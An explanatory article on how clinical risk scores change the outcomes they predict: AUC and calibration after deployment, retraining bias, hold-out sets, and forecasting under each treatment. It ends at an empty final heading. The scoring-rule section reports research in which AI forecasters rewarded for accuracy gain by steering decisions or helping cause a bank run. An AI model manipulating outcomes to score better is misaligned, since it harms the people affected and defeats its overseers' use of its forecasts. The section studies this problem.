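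An alert can also fail to help. It helps only if staff see it in time, believe it, and respond with an effective treatment they would not have given anyway. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients on a ward would develop low blood pressure. The alert identifies 60 of them, staff respond in 30 cases, and treatment prevents the problem in 10. The rate falls from 10 to 9 percent. A trial would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, so a smaller trial could easily find no effect even though the alert worked. Alerts can also do harm if staff treat patients who were never going to get worse, or neglect other patients while responding.

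Balcarcel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that few intensive-care models had improved patients' outcomes, despite much research and often high accuracy. They think one reason is that developers usually ignore how treatment affects the outcome. They also complain that many people want to build these models into hospital record systems quickly, as if this carried no risk.

A hospital could record how often clinicians follow an alert's recommendations. If they usually do and fewer patients get worse than the model predicted, the alert may be working. But the same would happen if the model had exaggerated the risk from the start and the treatment did nothing. To find out which explanation is right, the hospital could switch the alert on in randomly chosen wards and compare their patients with those in the other wards.

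## Why can a risk score stay accurate while patients do worse?

A risk score can stay accurate while patients do worse because accuracy measures how well forecasts match outcomes, not how good the outcomes are. If doctors withhold a useful treatment from patients with a poor forecast, those patients do even worse, and the difference between their outcomes and other patients' becomes easier to predict from the score.

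In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues work out when a risk score can stay accurate while patients do worse. They show that a rise in a score's AUC after doctors start using it can indicate harm to patients, and a fall can indicate benefit.

### Withholding radiotherapy from the wrong patients

The main example is an imaginary medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using it less. The centre decides to give it only to the patients who will probably live longest, assuming the side effects are worth it for them. Researchers use the centre's old records to build a score that predicts six-month survival from how fast a patient's tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they get worse forecasts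 and lose the treatment.

But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in this example slow-growing ones don't respond to it, so the centre now treats only patients who won't benefit.

Suppose the centre has 200 patients, half with each kind of tumour:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
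| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |
| AUC of the score | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The AUC is calculated by pairing every patient who survived with every patient who died. It is the share of pairs in which the survivor has the better forecast, with ties counted as half. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 120 patients survive and 80 die, which makes 9,600 pairs. The survivor has the better forecast in 3,500 of them and 4,600 are ties, so the AUC is (3,500 + 2,300) / 9,600, or 0.60. Under the new policy there are 10,000 pairs. The survivor has the better forecast in 4,900 of them and 4,200 are ties, so the AUC is 0.70.

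When a score has only two values, its AUC is the average of the percentage of survivors who had the good forecast and the percentage of deaths with the poor one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues use this simple formula in their proofs. The two percentages were 58 and 63 before the change, and both are 70 after it.

Anyone who looked only at the AUC would think the score was working better than it had on the old records, even though 20 more of the 200 patients had died within six months.

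The centre wanted to spare patients the side effects of radiotherapy, and some people with a few months to live might accept a lower chance of survival in exchange. But the centre could have spared just as many people by withdrawing radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours instead, and survival would have stayed at 60 percent. The AUC would also have stayed at 0.60, so a manager who chose between the two policies by AUC would choose the one with more deaths.

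Doctors sometimes use forecasts to decide which patients to treat less intensively. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to stop doctors from overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science, gives a hypothetical example in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* (2025). A hospital is short of physiotherapists and reserves intensive rehabilitation after knee replacements for the patients predicted to recover best. The others get fewer sessions and recover slowly, as predicted.

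### When a higher AUC means harm

The theory covers a simple situation with one treatment, one outcome that either happens or doesn't, and one characteristic that divides patients into two groups. The outcome can be good, such as surviving for a year, or bad, such as a heart attack. Before the score existed, doctors treated either everyone or no one. With the score, they treat only the patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above some threshold.

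Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a score harmful if one of the groups does worse under the new policy than under the old one. They call a score self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. Their definition of self-fulfilling differs from the counterfactual test because it also includes a score that changed nobody's outcome.

Because doctors used to treat all patients alike, the new policy changes the treatment of only one group. A higher AUC means that the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart. In the radiotherapy example, only the patients with the poor forecast lost their treatment, so the gap can have widened only because they did worse. The same reasoning covers the other cases:

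| Who gets treatment under the score | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row describes many preventive treatments. Suppose 100 patients have a 40 percent risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10 percent risk. Doctors begin treating the high-risk group, whose risk falls to 25 percent. Heart attacks fall from 50 to 35, but the AUC also drops, from 0.70 to 0.63, because the two groups' risks are now closer together. A hospital might well withdraw the score for poor performance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect could partly explain disappointing results for real models, such as a widely used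 sepsis score.

If a treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with a good outlook, the AUC provably can't fall. This holds however accurate the score was on the old records, so a good result in earlier testing doesn't protect patients from harm.

In simulations restricted to treatments that help on average, using some scores harmed patients even though the AUC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. This did not require extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the two groups.

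The table doesn't apply if doctors already treated some patients and not others, as is normal in hospitals. Suppose they used to treat half the patients with a good outlook and half of those with a poor one, and now treat everyone in the first group and no one in the second. If treatment adds 20 percentage points to survival for patients with a good outlook and 10 for those with a poor one, survival rises by 10 points in the first group and falls by 5 in the second, so patients do better on average. If treatment instead adds 10 points for patients with a good outlook and 20 for those with a poor one, survival rises by 5 points in the first group and falls by 10 in the second, so patients do worse on average. The AUC rises in both cases.

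The mix of patients also has to stay the same. If 90 percent of the centre's patients, instead of half, had slow-growing tumours, the AUC under the original policy would be 0.54 rather than 0.60, even though nobody's chance of survival had changed.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these more complicated situations to future work. They recommend the table only for checking whether a score that a hospital introduced without proper testing has done harm. Few hospitals will meet the conditions even for that use. The table is more useful as proof that nobody can interpret a change in AUC without knowing how doctors treated patients before they had the score.

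### What calibration can show

The radiotherapy score fails a calibration check. It predicted that 50 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 30 percent did.

This is an example of a general result. The change in a group's outcome is the change in the proportion treated multiplied by the treatment effect. For the patients with fast-growing tumours, the proportion treated fell from 1 to 0 and the effect of treatment was 20 percentage points:

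(0 − 1) × 20 = −20 points

A score calibrated under the old policy stays calibrated under the new one only if this product is zero for every group. So in each group, either treatment didn't change or the change made no difference to outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a score calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions.

If a risk score leads doctors to save lives, fewer patients will die than it predicted, so the score will look poorly calibrated. Yet hospitals usually take good calibration as a reason to keep a score.

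The direction of the error is also informative. If the forecasts were right under the old policy and nothing else has changed, the new policy has harmed patients who do worse than forecast and helped those who do better. Calibration is therefore a better warning sign than the AUC here, although researchers report it much less often.

Checking calibration and AUC can still miss harm, because the proof relies on the two groups having different forecasts. Suppose the patients with a 50 percent forecast include equal numbers of men and women, and that withdrawing treatment lowers the women's survival to 40 percent but raises the men's to 60 percent. The average is still 50 percent, so the score is perfectly calibrated and its AUC hasn't changed, even though fewer women survive.

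Other changes in care can also hide the harm. If a new drug raised survival among patients with fast-growing tumours by 20 percentage points in the same year that they lost radiotherapy, 50 percent of them would survive, as forecast, but 70 percent might have survived with both treatments.

### Retraining on the new data

The usual remedy for a badly calibrated score is to retrain it on recent patients. At the cancer centre, the retrained score would predict 70 percent survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 30 percent for those with fast-growing ones. It would be well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.70, but doctors would still withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, and survival among those patients would stay at about 30 percent.

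The calibration theorem also applies to the second score. Introducing this score changes nothing, because doctors keep following the policy that produced its training data, but that policy is the harmful one. The old forecast of 50 percent was the model's only indication of how these patients fare with radiotherapy, and retraining removed it. The ECMO model whose predicted survival fell from 9 percent to zero is a more extreme example.

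Researchers first worried about the opposite case, in which a score appears to lose accuracy because it helps patients. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued that the better a model and the resulting treatment work, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate. They warned that refitting the model may not be the best response and proposed including treatment in it.

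Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, studied what happens when a hospital keeps refitting a risk score. In one of their examples, a score shows that patients on a certain drug are more likely to need emergency admission. Doctors take them off the drug, and admissions fall. The next model is fitted to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes, so the drug looks much safer than it is. If doctors trust the new model, they will leave the next patients on the drug.

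Liley and colleagues assume that a higher score always leads to more intervention, which lowers the risk. With repeated retraining, the forecasts either settle at a fixed point or, if the response to the score is too strong, end up alternating between two values, like those of the hospital whose nurses kept starting and stopping their phone calls. Even when the forecasts settle, the resulting policy generally prevents fewer bad outcomes than the same money could.

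They also show that a better method of fitting the model can make its measured performance worse. For example, a more accurate score could help doctors choose whom to treat, and the treatment could then prevent more of the outcomes the score predicted. The people in charge might then reject an update that improved the model.

When forecasts alternate between high and low, somebody will probably notice a problem. The problem with the radiotherapy score is harder to notice. At the cancer centre, a poor forecast leads to less treatment and therefore worse outcomes, so each new model makes much the same forecasts as the last.

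One solution is to keep the old score and use the new one alongside it. Doctors first act on the original forecast, and the second model then estimates the risk that remains. In the admissions example, doctors would still take patients off the dangerous drug and then address the remaining risk. Liley and colleagues found that this brings all patients towards the same level of risk under simplified conditions, but that the forecasts become chaotic under other conditions. There is also no limit on how much treatment this approach might require.

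Another approach is to model the treatment explicitly, as Sperrin and colleagues suggested in reply to Lenert in 2019. This requires data on what doctors did in response to each score, and often on the patient's condition at several points afterward. Many hospitals don't record this well enough.

### Keeping some patients out

A simpler solution is a hold-out group, a random selection of patients for whom nobody calculates the score. The hospital retrains the model only on these patients, so the score's effect on treatment doesn't distort the new forecasts. Liley and colleagues point out that a random hold-out group also works like a clinical trial, because the hospital can compare the group's outcomes with those of other patients.

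Patients in the hold-out group miss any benefit of the score, which is an ethical problem. In the heart-attack example, where treatment lowers the risk from 40 to 25 percent, holding out 100 high-risk patients would lead to about 15 extra heart attacks. The hospital could then estimate the untreated risk to within about 10 percentage points. To halve that margin, it would have to hold out 400 patients, which would lead to about 60 extra heart attacks.

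Because precision improves so slowly, there is usually a size beyond which the drawbacks of enlarging the hold-out group outweigh the benefits. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) give methods for finding this size in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* and apply them to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy. They consider hold-out groups safe and easy to implement. A small group is easier to justify when the score will later guide the care of a very large number of people, since they all benefit from accurate forecasts.

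But a score that guides many people's care can also harm many people. At the cancer centre, 50 percent of the held-out patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, compared with 30 percent of those whose care the score guided. If nobody has tested whether a score helps, leaving patients out may not put them at a disadvantage, which is a strong argument for having a hold-out group when a score is new. The argument gets weaker once there is good evidence of a benefit, and it would be hard to defend withholding a score known to save lives just to keep its calibration up to date.

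*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) discusses the problem in terms of doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' choices and treating them fairly. Fairness depends partly on how the hospital chooses which patients go without the score. Leaving out a whole clinic is easier to organise than leaving out individuals, but it puts all the risk on the people who live nearby. If the hospital leaves out individuals, a doctor who has learned from the score which kinds of patients are in danger may treat the held-out patients differently too, and their outcomes will no longer show what happens without the score.

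### Rewarding accuracy

In the cases so far, nobody has been trying to make the forecasts come true, but a forecaster who earns more for being accurate has a reason to try. Economists and statisticians have long used proper scoring rules, such as squared error, under which people get the best expected score by saying what they believe. But the theory assumes that the forecaster can't influence the outcome. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, as Boeken and colleagues note.

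*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care example in which a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent risk without the extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. No single forecast is right for these patients. If it is above 70 percent, they get the care and only 20 percent die. If it is 70 percent or lower, they don't get it and 90 percent die.

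The most accurate forecast available is 70 percent. It is 20 points too low, with an expected squared error of 0.13, but any forecast above 70 percent has an error of at least 0.41. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would therefore choose 70 percent. Patients would then not get the extra care, and more than four times as many would die as with it.

Scoring a forecaster on accuracy can also reward one correct forecast more than another. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Because readers react to the prediction, a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would be correct if published. The expected squared error is 0.09 for a forecast of 10 or 90 percent but 0.24 for 60 percent, because an event with a 60 percent chance is harder to predict.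 The AI therefore has no reason to choose 10 percent, which probably saves the bank, over 90 percent, which probably ruins it. If the lowest correct forecast were 20 percent instead, its error would be 0.16, and the AI would score better by predicting 90 percent and helping to cause the run.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest, unless it is at the extremes. The size of the error depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. With squared error and two possible outcomes, if changing the forecast by one percentage point moves the true probability by 0.2 points, the best-scoring forecast can be off by up to 10 points.

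For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that make the error as small as one likes. But these rules are impractical because they might have to pay millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and only cents near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that doesn't.

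An ordinary risk score is a formula fitted to old records. It involves no planning, because the fitting process doesn't account for what doctors will do with the result. But Hudson notes that selection can have the same effect as planning. If hospitals try several scores and keep the ones with the highest AUC after a year of use, they will tend to keep scores like the radiotherapy one, although nobody designed them to do harm.

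Asking for separate forecasts with and without extra care doesn't remove the incentive, as in the earlier example of a doctor choosing between two treatments. If the forecasts were honest, doctors would give these patients the care, and the expected squared error would be 0.16. If the forecaster claimed that more than 90 percent would die even with the care, doctors would withhold it, and the expected error would be only 0.09.

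Hudson's solution is to score two forecasters on how much more accurate each is than the other. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the doctors towards a more predictable outcome, because that helps the rival just as much. Suppose one forecaster says that 95 percent of patients will die even with extra care, while the other honestly says 20 percent. For each option, the doctors go by the more hopeful forecast, so they provide the care. About 20 percent of the patients die, and the dishonest forecaster has an expected error of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for the rival. Exaggerating how well a treatment works doesn't help either, because the doctors would choose that treatment and see how well it actually works.

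Hudson tested this in a small simulated environment with eight possible actions, using a training method that accounted for each forecast's effect on the decision. Models trained this way without competition learned to steer decisions towards predictable outcomes. Their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate across all eight. Models trained to compete gave more accurate forecasts across all the actions and led to better decisions.

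The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. In a hospital, two models trained on the same records would probably make the same mistakes. If both were trained on patients who never received radiotherapy, they could both wrongly predict that it would not help, and competition between them would not correct the error.

### How to detect harm

To find out whether a score harms patients, a hospital has to record how many patients in each group got the treatment and how they fared, both before and after doctors started using the score. At the cancer centre, these records would show that the proportion of patients with fast-growing tumours who got radiotherapy fell from 100 percent to none and that their survival fell from 50 to 30 percent, which would be reason to suspect the score was harming them.

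It wouldn't be proof, because other things change over time. The centre might have started admitting sicker patients that year, or changed some other part of their care.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test. Researchers randomly choose which doctors, wards or hospitals get the score, then compare patient outcomes between the two groups. This suits a risk score because the score affects patients by changing how doctors make decisions. If individual patients were randomised instead, a doctor who saw the score for only some of them might start to treat the others differently too.

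Cluster trials have to be larger, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. If researchers assigned patients individually, they would need about 390 in each group to detect a fall in survival from 60 to 50 percent, the same number as for the stock recommendations with those rates. In a cluster trial, they multiply that number by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between hospitals. With 50 patients per hospital and a ρ of 0.02, they would need about twice as many patients, or roughly 16 hospitals in each group.

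The trial also has to compare how patients fare at hospitals with and without the radiotherapy score. If it compared only the AUC, the score would look like a success even if patients did worse. A comparison of average survival alone could miss harm to a small group, so researchers should decide beforehand which groups to examine separately.

Balcarcel and colleagues agree that randomised trials provide the best evidence but point out that they are expensive and can take years. By the time the results are in, patients and treatments may have changed so much that the model needs updating and testing again. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest smaller clinical studies when a cluster trial isn't feasible. They would also prefer researchers to start with a different kind of model, one that forecasts a patient's outcome under each treatment.

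### What regulators have asked for

Official guidance has mostly focused on accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues examined two sets of principles from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), published in 2021 and 2023, and a 2023 paper from the European Medicines Agency. All three documents recommended monitoring AI models after their introduction, but mainly for predictive performance. In the radiotherapy example, a centre that monitored the AUC would find nothing wrong.

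Liley and colleagues had already called a 2019 FDA proposal "potentially seriously flawed" because of the problems with retraining. The proposal would let companies update a model after approval if they had a plan for monitoring its performance. At the time, European countries treated an updated score as a new product that needed its own evaluation. This approach is slower, but it would give somebody a chance to check whether patients were doing better.

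Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at the University of Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre in April 2025 that the rules were changing quickly around the world but still focused mainly on performance. He also said that the British health service did not yet use such models very widely.

TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, doesn't require researchers to describe how a model's forecasts and the resulting treatment might affect its later performance, according to Balcarcel and colleagues. They want future rules to include continuous auditing, monitoring after a model is introduced, and periodic recalibration.

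Requiring hospitals to recalibrate their risk scores could make matters worse unless they must also report treatments and outcomes. The cancer centre could meet the requirement by recalibrating its score every year and still withhold radiotherapy from the patients who would benefit from it.

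## Is estimating a causal effect the same as choosing an intervention?

No, because choosing well sometimes only requires knowing which option is better. A badly wrong estimate of a treatment's effect can still lead a doctor to the best choice, and even a small error can lead to the wrong one. But doctors and patients usually also need to know how much better an option is, and hospital records can mislead them badly enough that they choose the worse one.

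People can easily confuse predicting who is likely to become ill, estimating how much a treatment would help each patient, and deciding whom to treat. An ordinary risk score only estimates each patient's chance of becoming ill.

### One place, two patients

Suppose a clinic has one place left on a treatment programme and two patients who want it. Without treatment, patient A has a 30 percent risk of stroke and patient B has a 15 percent risk. Treatment would cut A's risk by 2 percentage points, to 28 percent, and B's by 6, to 9 percent.

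If a clinic can treat only one of two patients and ranks them by risk, it will treat A, who is more likely to have a stroke, even though B would benefit three times as much. Among 100 such pairs, there would be 43 strokes if the clinic always treated A and 39 if it always treated B.

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, express the difference in formulas. Let Y(1) be a patient's outcome with treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it, counting 1 for avoiding a stroke and 0 for having one. Let x stand for what the clinic knows about the patient, and E for an average. The conditional treatment effect is the average difference that treatment makes to patients with those characteristics:

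effect(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

The best action is the one with the best average outcome:

best action(x) = the action a with the largest E[Y(a) | x]

If there are enough places, the clinic should treat everyone whose effect is above zero, or above some minimum that makes up for the cost and side effects. If there is only one place, it should treat the patient with the largest effect. Regret is the loss from choosing something else:

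regret = E[Y(best action) − Y(chosen action)]

Giving the place to A has a regret of 6 − 2 = 4 points, which is the four extra strokes per 100 pairs.

Statisticians usually judge estimates by how close they are to the true effects, but regret depends only on the choice. Here are two sets of estimates the clinic might have:

| | Effect on A | Effect on B | Average error | Who gets the place | Regret |
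|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 2 | 6 | – | B | 0 |
| Exaggerated estimates | 6 | 12 | 5 | B | 0 |
| Closer estimates | 4.5 | 4 | 2.25 | A | 4 |

The exaggerated estimates are two or three times too high, but they put the patients in the right order. The closer estimates don't, even though they have less than half the error.

### Why rough estimates can be enough

Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that a model that guides decisions should, if possible, be good at choosing whom to treat, even if that makes it less accurate about the size of the effect. They also argue that confounded data can be as good for this purpose as unconfounded data, or better, and that a model that doesn't estimate effects at all may choose just as well as one that does.

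To see why training for the decision can help, suppose a clinic treats everyone who would gain more than 3 points. Estimating a patient's gain as 20 points when it is really 25 doesn't change the decision, but estimating it as 2.5 when it is really 3.5 does. Yet squared error counts the first mistake 25 times as much as the second. *Treatment effect estimation for optimal decision-making* (Frauen, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2025) proves that some of the best methods for estimating effects can be suboptimal for decisions, because they put too much weight on accuracy far from the cut-off. It proposes a training objective that balances accurate estimates against good decisions.

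Making good decisions can also require much less data than estimating effects accurately. Casacuberta and Hardt (2026), in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, consider a programme that can treat only some of M groups of people, such as age brackets. Researchers need a number of people proportional to M/ε² to estimate every group's effect to within ε, but they usually need only about M/ε to choose groups whose total benefit is within a fraction ε of the greatest possible. With 20 groups and an ε of 0.05, that is 400 people instead of 8,000, ignoring constant factors.

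This works because even a rough estimate can show that a group is far above or below the cut-off. Groups close to the cut-off have similar effects, so confusing them does little harm. The method works less well when many groups are close enough to the cut-off to confuse but far enough from it for mistakes to matter. Casacuberta and Hardt tested it on five datasets from randomised trials, some of them in healthcare, and found nearly optimal allocations with even fewer people than their theory required. But they had to treat the estimates from each full dataset as the truth, and their theory doesn't cover confounding or treatments that harm some groups.

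Treating either of two groups may produce the same total benefit, but the people in them still care which group gets treated. McFowland (2022), in a commentary on Fernández-Loría and Provost's paper, gives the example of an advertisement for a high-interest loan. If members of a minority are very slightly more likely to respond than otherwise identical customers, a strict cut-off could mean that all of them see the advertisement and nobody else does. A clinic could likewise refuse treatment to an entire age group over a difference of a tenth of a point.

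### Biased data and predictions that ignore treatment

Confounded data can lead to good decisions if the bias doesn't change how patients rank by estimated effect. Suppose doctors have tended to treat people who were already healthier, and this adds 4 points to the apparent effect on patients like A and 6 points to the effect on patients like B. The clinic's records then produce the exaggerated estimates in the table. With enough records, B will always have the larger estimate.

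A small randomised trial avoids this bias but is much more affected by chance. With 100 treated and 100 untreated patients of each type, it would put A ahead about three times in ten. The biased records would therefore lead to better decisions than the trial.

But if the bias had added 6 points for A and 1 point for B, the records would show effects of 8 and 7, and A would get the place however many records there were. McFowland objects that people usually can't tell whether the bias in their data helps or reverses the choice. This objection is strong because a larger trial at least gets closer to the truth. With 1,000 patients in each of its four groups, it would wrongly rank A first only about one time in 20.

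A model that only predicts who will have a stroke can also work well for choosing whom to treat, if the patients at greatest risk gain most from treatment. If treatment cut everyone's risk by a fifth, A would gain 6 points and B would gain 3, so ranking patients by risk would be right. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that doctors expect cholesterol-lowering drugs to help patients more if they are at high risk of heart disease. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (2024) says that many decisions don't need accurate effect estimates, but that it can be critical to know whether the effect is positive or negative.

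Predicted risk is not always a good guide to who should be treated. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) cites work by Sharma and Wilder on randomised trial data, which suggests that the benefit of treatment often doesn't rise steadily with predicted risk. Someone at high risk may already be too ill for the treatment to help much.

Fernández-Loría and Provost illustrate their argument with 13,979,592 records from the advertising company Criteo. Eligibility to see the advertisements was random, so the records can be used to evaluate any rule for choosing whom to target. Suppose that, among the people a rule selects, 5 percent of those eligible for the advertisements visit the advertiser's website, compared with 4 percent of the others. The advertisements then bring in about 10,000 extra visits for every million people selected. A model that only predicts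 visits will do well on this test if the likely visitors are also the people the advertisements influence most.

Trying this in advertising is low-risk because showing an advertisement to the wrong person costs very little, and the company can soon run another experiment. Mistakes in hospitals can kill people, and hospitals can't experiment as freely.

### The asthma patients

In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and also safer for people who don't need hospital care.

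*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method produced the surprising rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than the others. Doctors also suggested that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and so get help sooner, according to Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

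Suppose 5 percent of asthma patients die if they get intensive care in hospital and 25 percent die if they stay at home. For other patients, the figures are 10 percent and 12 percent. If all the asthma patients and half of the others had gone to hospital, a score based on the records would put the risk at 5 percent for asthma patients and 11 percent for the others. A hospital that gave its only bed to the patient with the higher score would choose a patient without asthma, lowering that patient's risk of death by 2 percentage points. The bed would have lowered an asthma patient's risk by 20 points, so the regret is 18 points.

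Here, both a non-causal target and the hospital's own data lead to the wrong choice. Training a model for the decision would not help either. If every asthma patient in the records had gone to intensive care, the records would not show how such patients do at home.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each characteristic a weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, but they couldn't see what other mistakes the networks might make. For instance, if pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home.

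Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted newer models to the records of 14,199 of the patients, 1,542 of whom had died. Their best model was easy to inspect and had an AUC of about 0.86, against 0.84 for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more intensive care.

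Correcting such a model by hand is better than leaving it alone, but it requires guesswork. Removing the weight on asthma would give asthma patients the same risk as similar patients without asthma, which would still be too low for an asthma patient at home. Raising the weight means guessing how much higher the risk should be. The researchers noticed the asthma rule because it made no medical sense, and they might have missed an equally dangerous mistake that sounded plausible.

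Checking the score's calibration would not have revealed the problem, because the score was accurate for patients who received the usual care. Suppose half of a group of patients took a drug and 20 percent of the group died. The deaths might have been 10 percent of those who took the drug and 30 percent of those who didn't, or the reverse. A score of 20 percent is perfectly calibrated in both cases, though the drug prevents deaths in the first and causes them in the second.

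*2-Step Agent* (2026) gives a more general mathematical version of this problem, in which someone tries to estimate a treatment's effect from a correct forecast. If this person is wrong about how much treatment past patients received, they conclude that a helpful treatment is harmful. Learning the true average amount of treatment is enough to correct the mistake.

### When the size of the effect matters

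Even when estimates put patients in the right order, doctors may need to know the size of the effect to weigh it against side effects. Suppose the stroke treatment causes a serious complication in 4 percent of patients, and both A and B would consider this as bad as a stroke. Treatment is worthwhile for B, whose stroke risk falls by 6 points, but not for A, whose risk falls by only 2. With the exaggerated estimates of 6 points for A and 12 for B, it looks worthwhile for both. If a second place became available, the clinic would treat A and do more harm than good.

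Patients also need to know the size of the effect to give informed consent. With a true effect of 6 points, about 17 patients like B have to take the treatment to prevent one stroke, but the exaggerated estimate would put the number at about eight. Someone might reasonably accept the treatment at one in eight and refuse it at one in 17, so it isn't enough for the doctor to explain that B would benefit more than A.

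Fernández-Loría and Provost accept that effect estimates are still useful for evaluating an intervention. If each place on the programme costs $30,000, preventing a stroke in patients like B costs $500,000. The exaggerated estimate would halve that figure, and a health service might then expand a programme it would otherwise have closed.

*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to estimate effects before making decisions. The estimates show which people a treatment helps. They come with measures of uncertainty, which help researchers rule out treatments that don't work. Estimating an effect properly also means stating the assumptions under which the effect can be learned from the data.

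The need to state assumptions seems the most important of these. Anyone estimating the effect of hospital admission on asthma patients would have had to ask whether enough of them had been at home for a comparison, but someone who only wanted an accurate forecast had no reason to ask this.

Ge and colleagues note that researchers often skip estimating effects and look directly for the best treatment policy. But most methods for doing this depend on the same causal assumptions as effect estimation, even when researchers don't mention them.

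### Forecasting the outcome under each option

A prediction under intervention is a forecast of what will happen if doctors give or withhold a particular treatment. For patient A, it would be a 30 percent risk without treatment and a 28 percent risk with it. The clinic can see the risk, the treatment's effect and the best choice from this forecast.

Zezulka and Genin argue that forecasts should take this form whenever people use them to decide who gets help. They point out that "high risk" and "low risk" are ambiguous when someone is about to make a decision:

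| What a doctor might take the forecast to mean | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, whatever you do | Low | Low |
| Low risk, unless you treat | Low | High |
| High risk, whatever you do | High | High |
| High risk, unless you treat | High | Low |

An ordinary risk score has none of these meanings. It is the risk if doctors carry on as usual, which mixes the outcomes with and without treatment:

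Y = Y(1) × D + Y(0) × (1 − D)

D is 1 for patients who get the treatment and 0 for those who don't. If doctors have treated half of the patients like B, B's score will be 12 percent, halfway between 9 and 15.

In the pneumonia example, asthma patients were at low risk as long as they went to intensive care. A doctor who thought they were at low risk regardless of treatment would send them home. The prediction would then be self-defeating, and the extra deaths would at least alert people to the mistake. A doctor who wrongly thinks a patient is at high risk regardless of treatment may withhold it, which hides the mistake, as in the coma cases.

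Forecasting both outcomes can also help people who disagree about whom to treat. Suppose one doctor wants to help the patient in most danger and another wants to prevent as many strokes as possible. A model designed for the first doctor would recommend A, and one designed for the second would recommend B. The doctors couldn't tell from the recommendations alone how much each patient would benefit. If they can see each patient's risk with and without treatment, the doctor who favours A may decide that a 2-point reduction in A's risk isn't worth giving up a 6-point reduction in B's.

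This is the main objection that Zezulka and Genin make to training models directly for decisions. They illustrate it with unemployed workers competing for places on training courses. Using Swiss records, they had previously estimated that giving places on effective courses to the workers at highest risk of long-term unemployment would narrow the gap between men's and women's chances of finding work without raising long-term unemployment overall. People who cared most about the worst-off and people who cared most about efficiency could therefore support the same policy, but they could not have discovered this from two competing lists of workers.

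They also reject two ways of adjusting a forecast to allow for its influence. One is to look for a fixed point, a forecast that is still accurate after people act on it. Giving asthma patients a middling risk score might lead to middling care and a middling death rate, so the forecast would be accurate, but more patients would die than necessary. The other is to exaggerate the patients' risk so that doctors admit them. This might save lives at first, but doctors who noticed the exaggeration could stop trusting the scores.

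The argument for forecasting both outcomes is convincing in a hospital, where the patient, the doctor and the manager may want different things. Forecasting both is less important for a company that only wants more people to visit its website and lets a computer decide who sees each advertisement.

### What these forecasts assume

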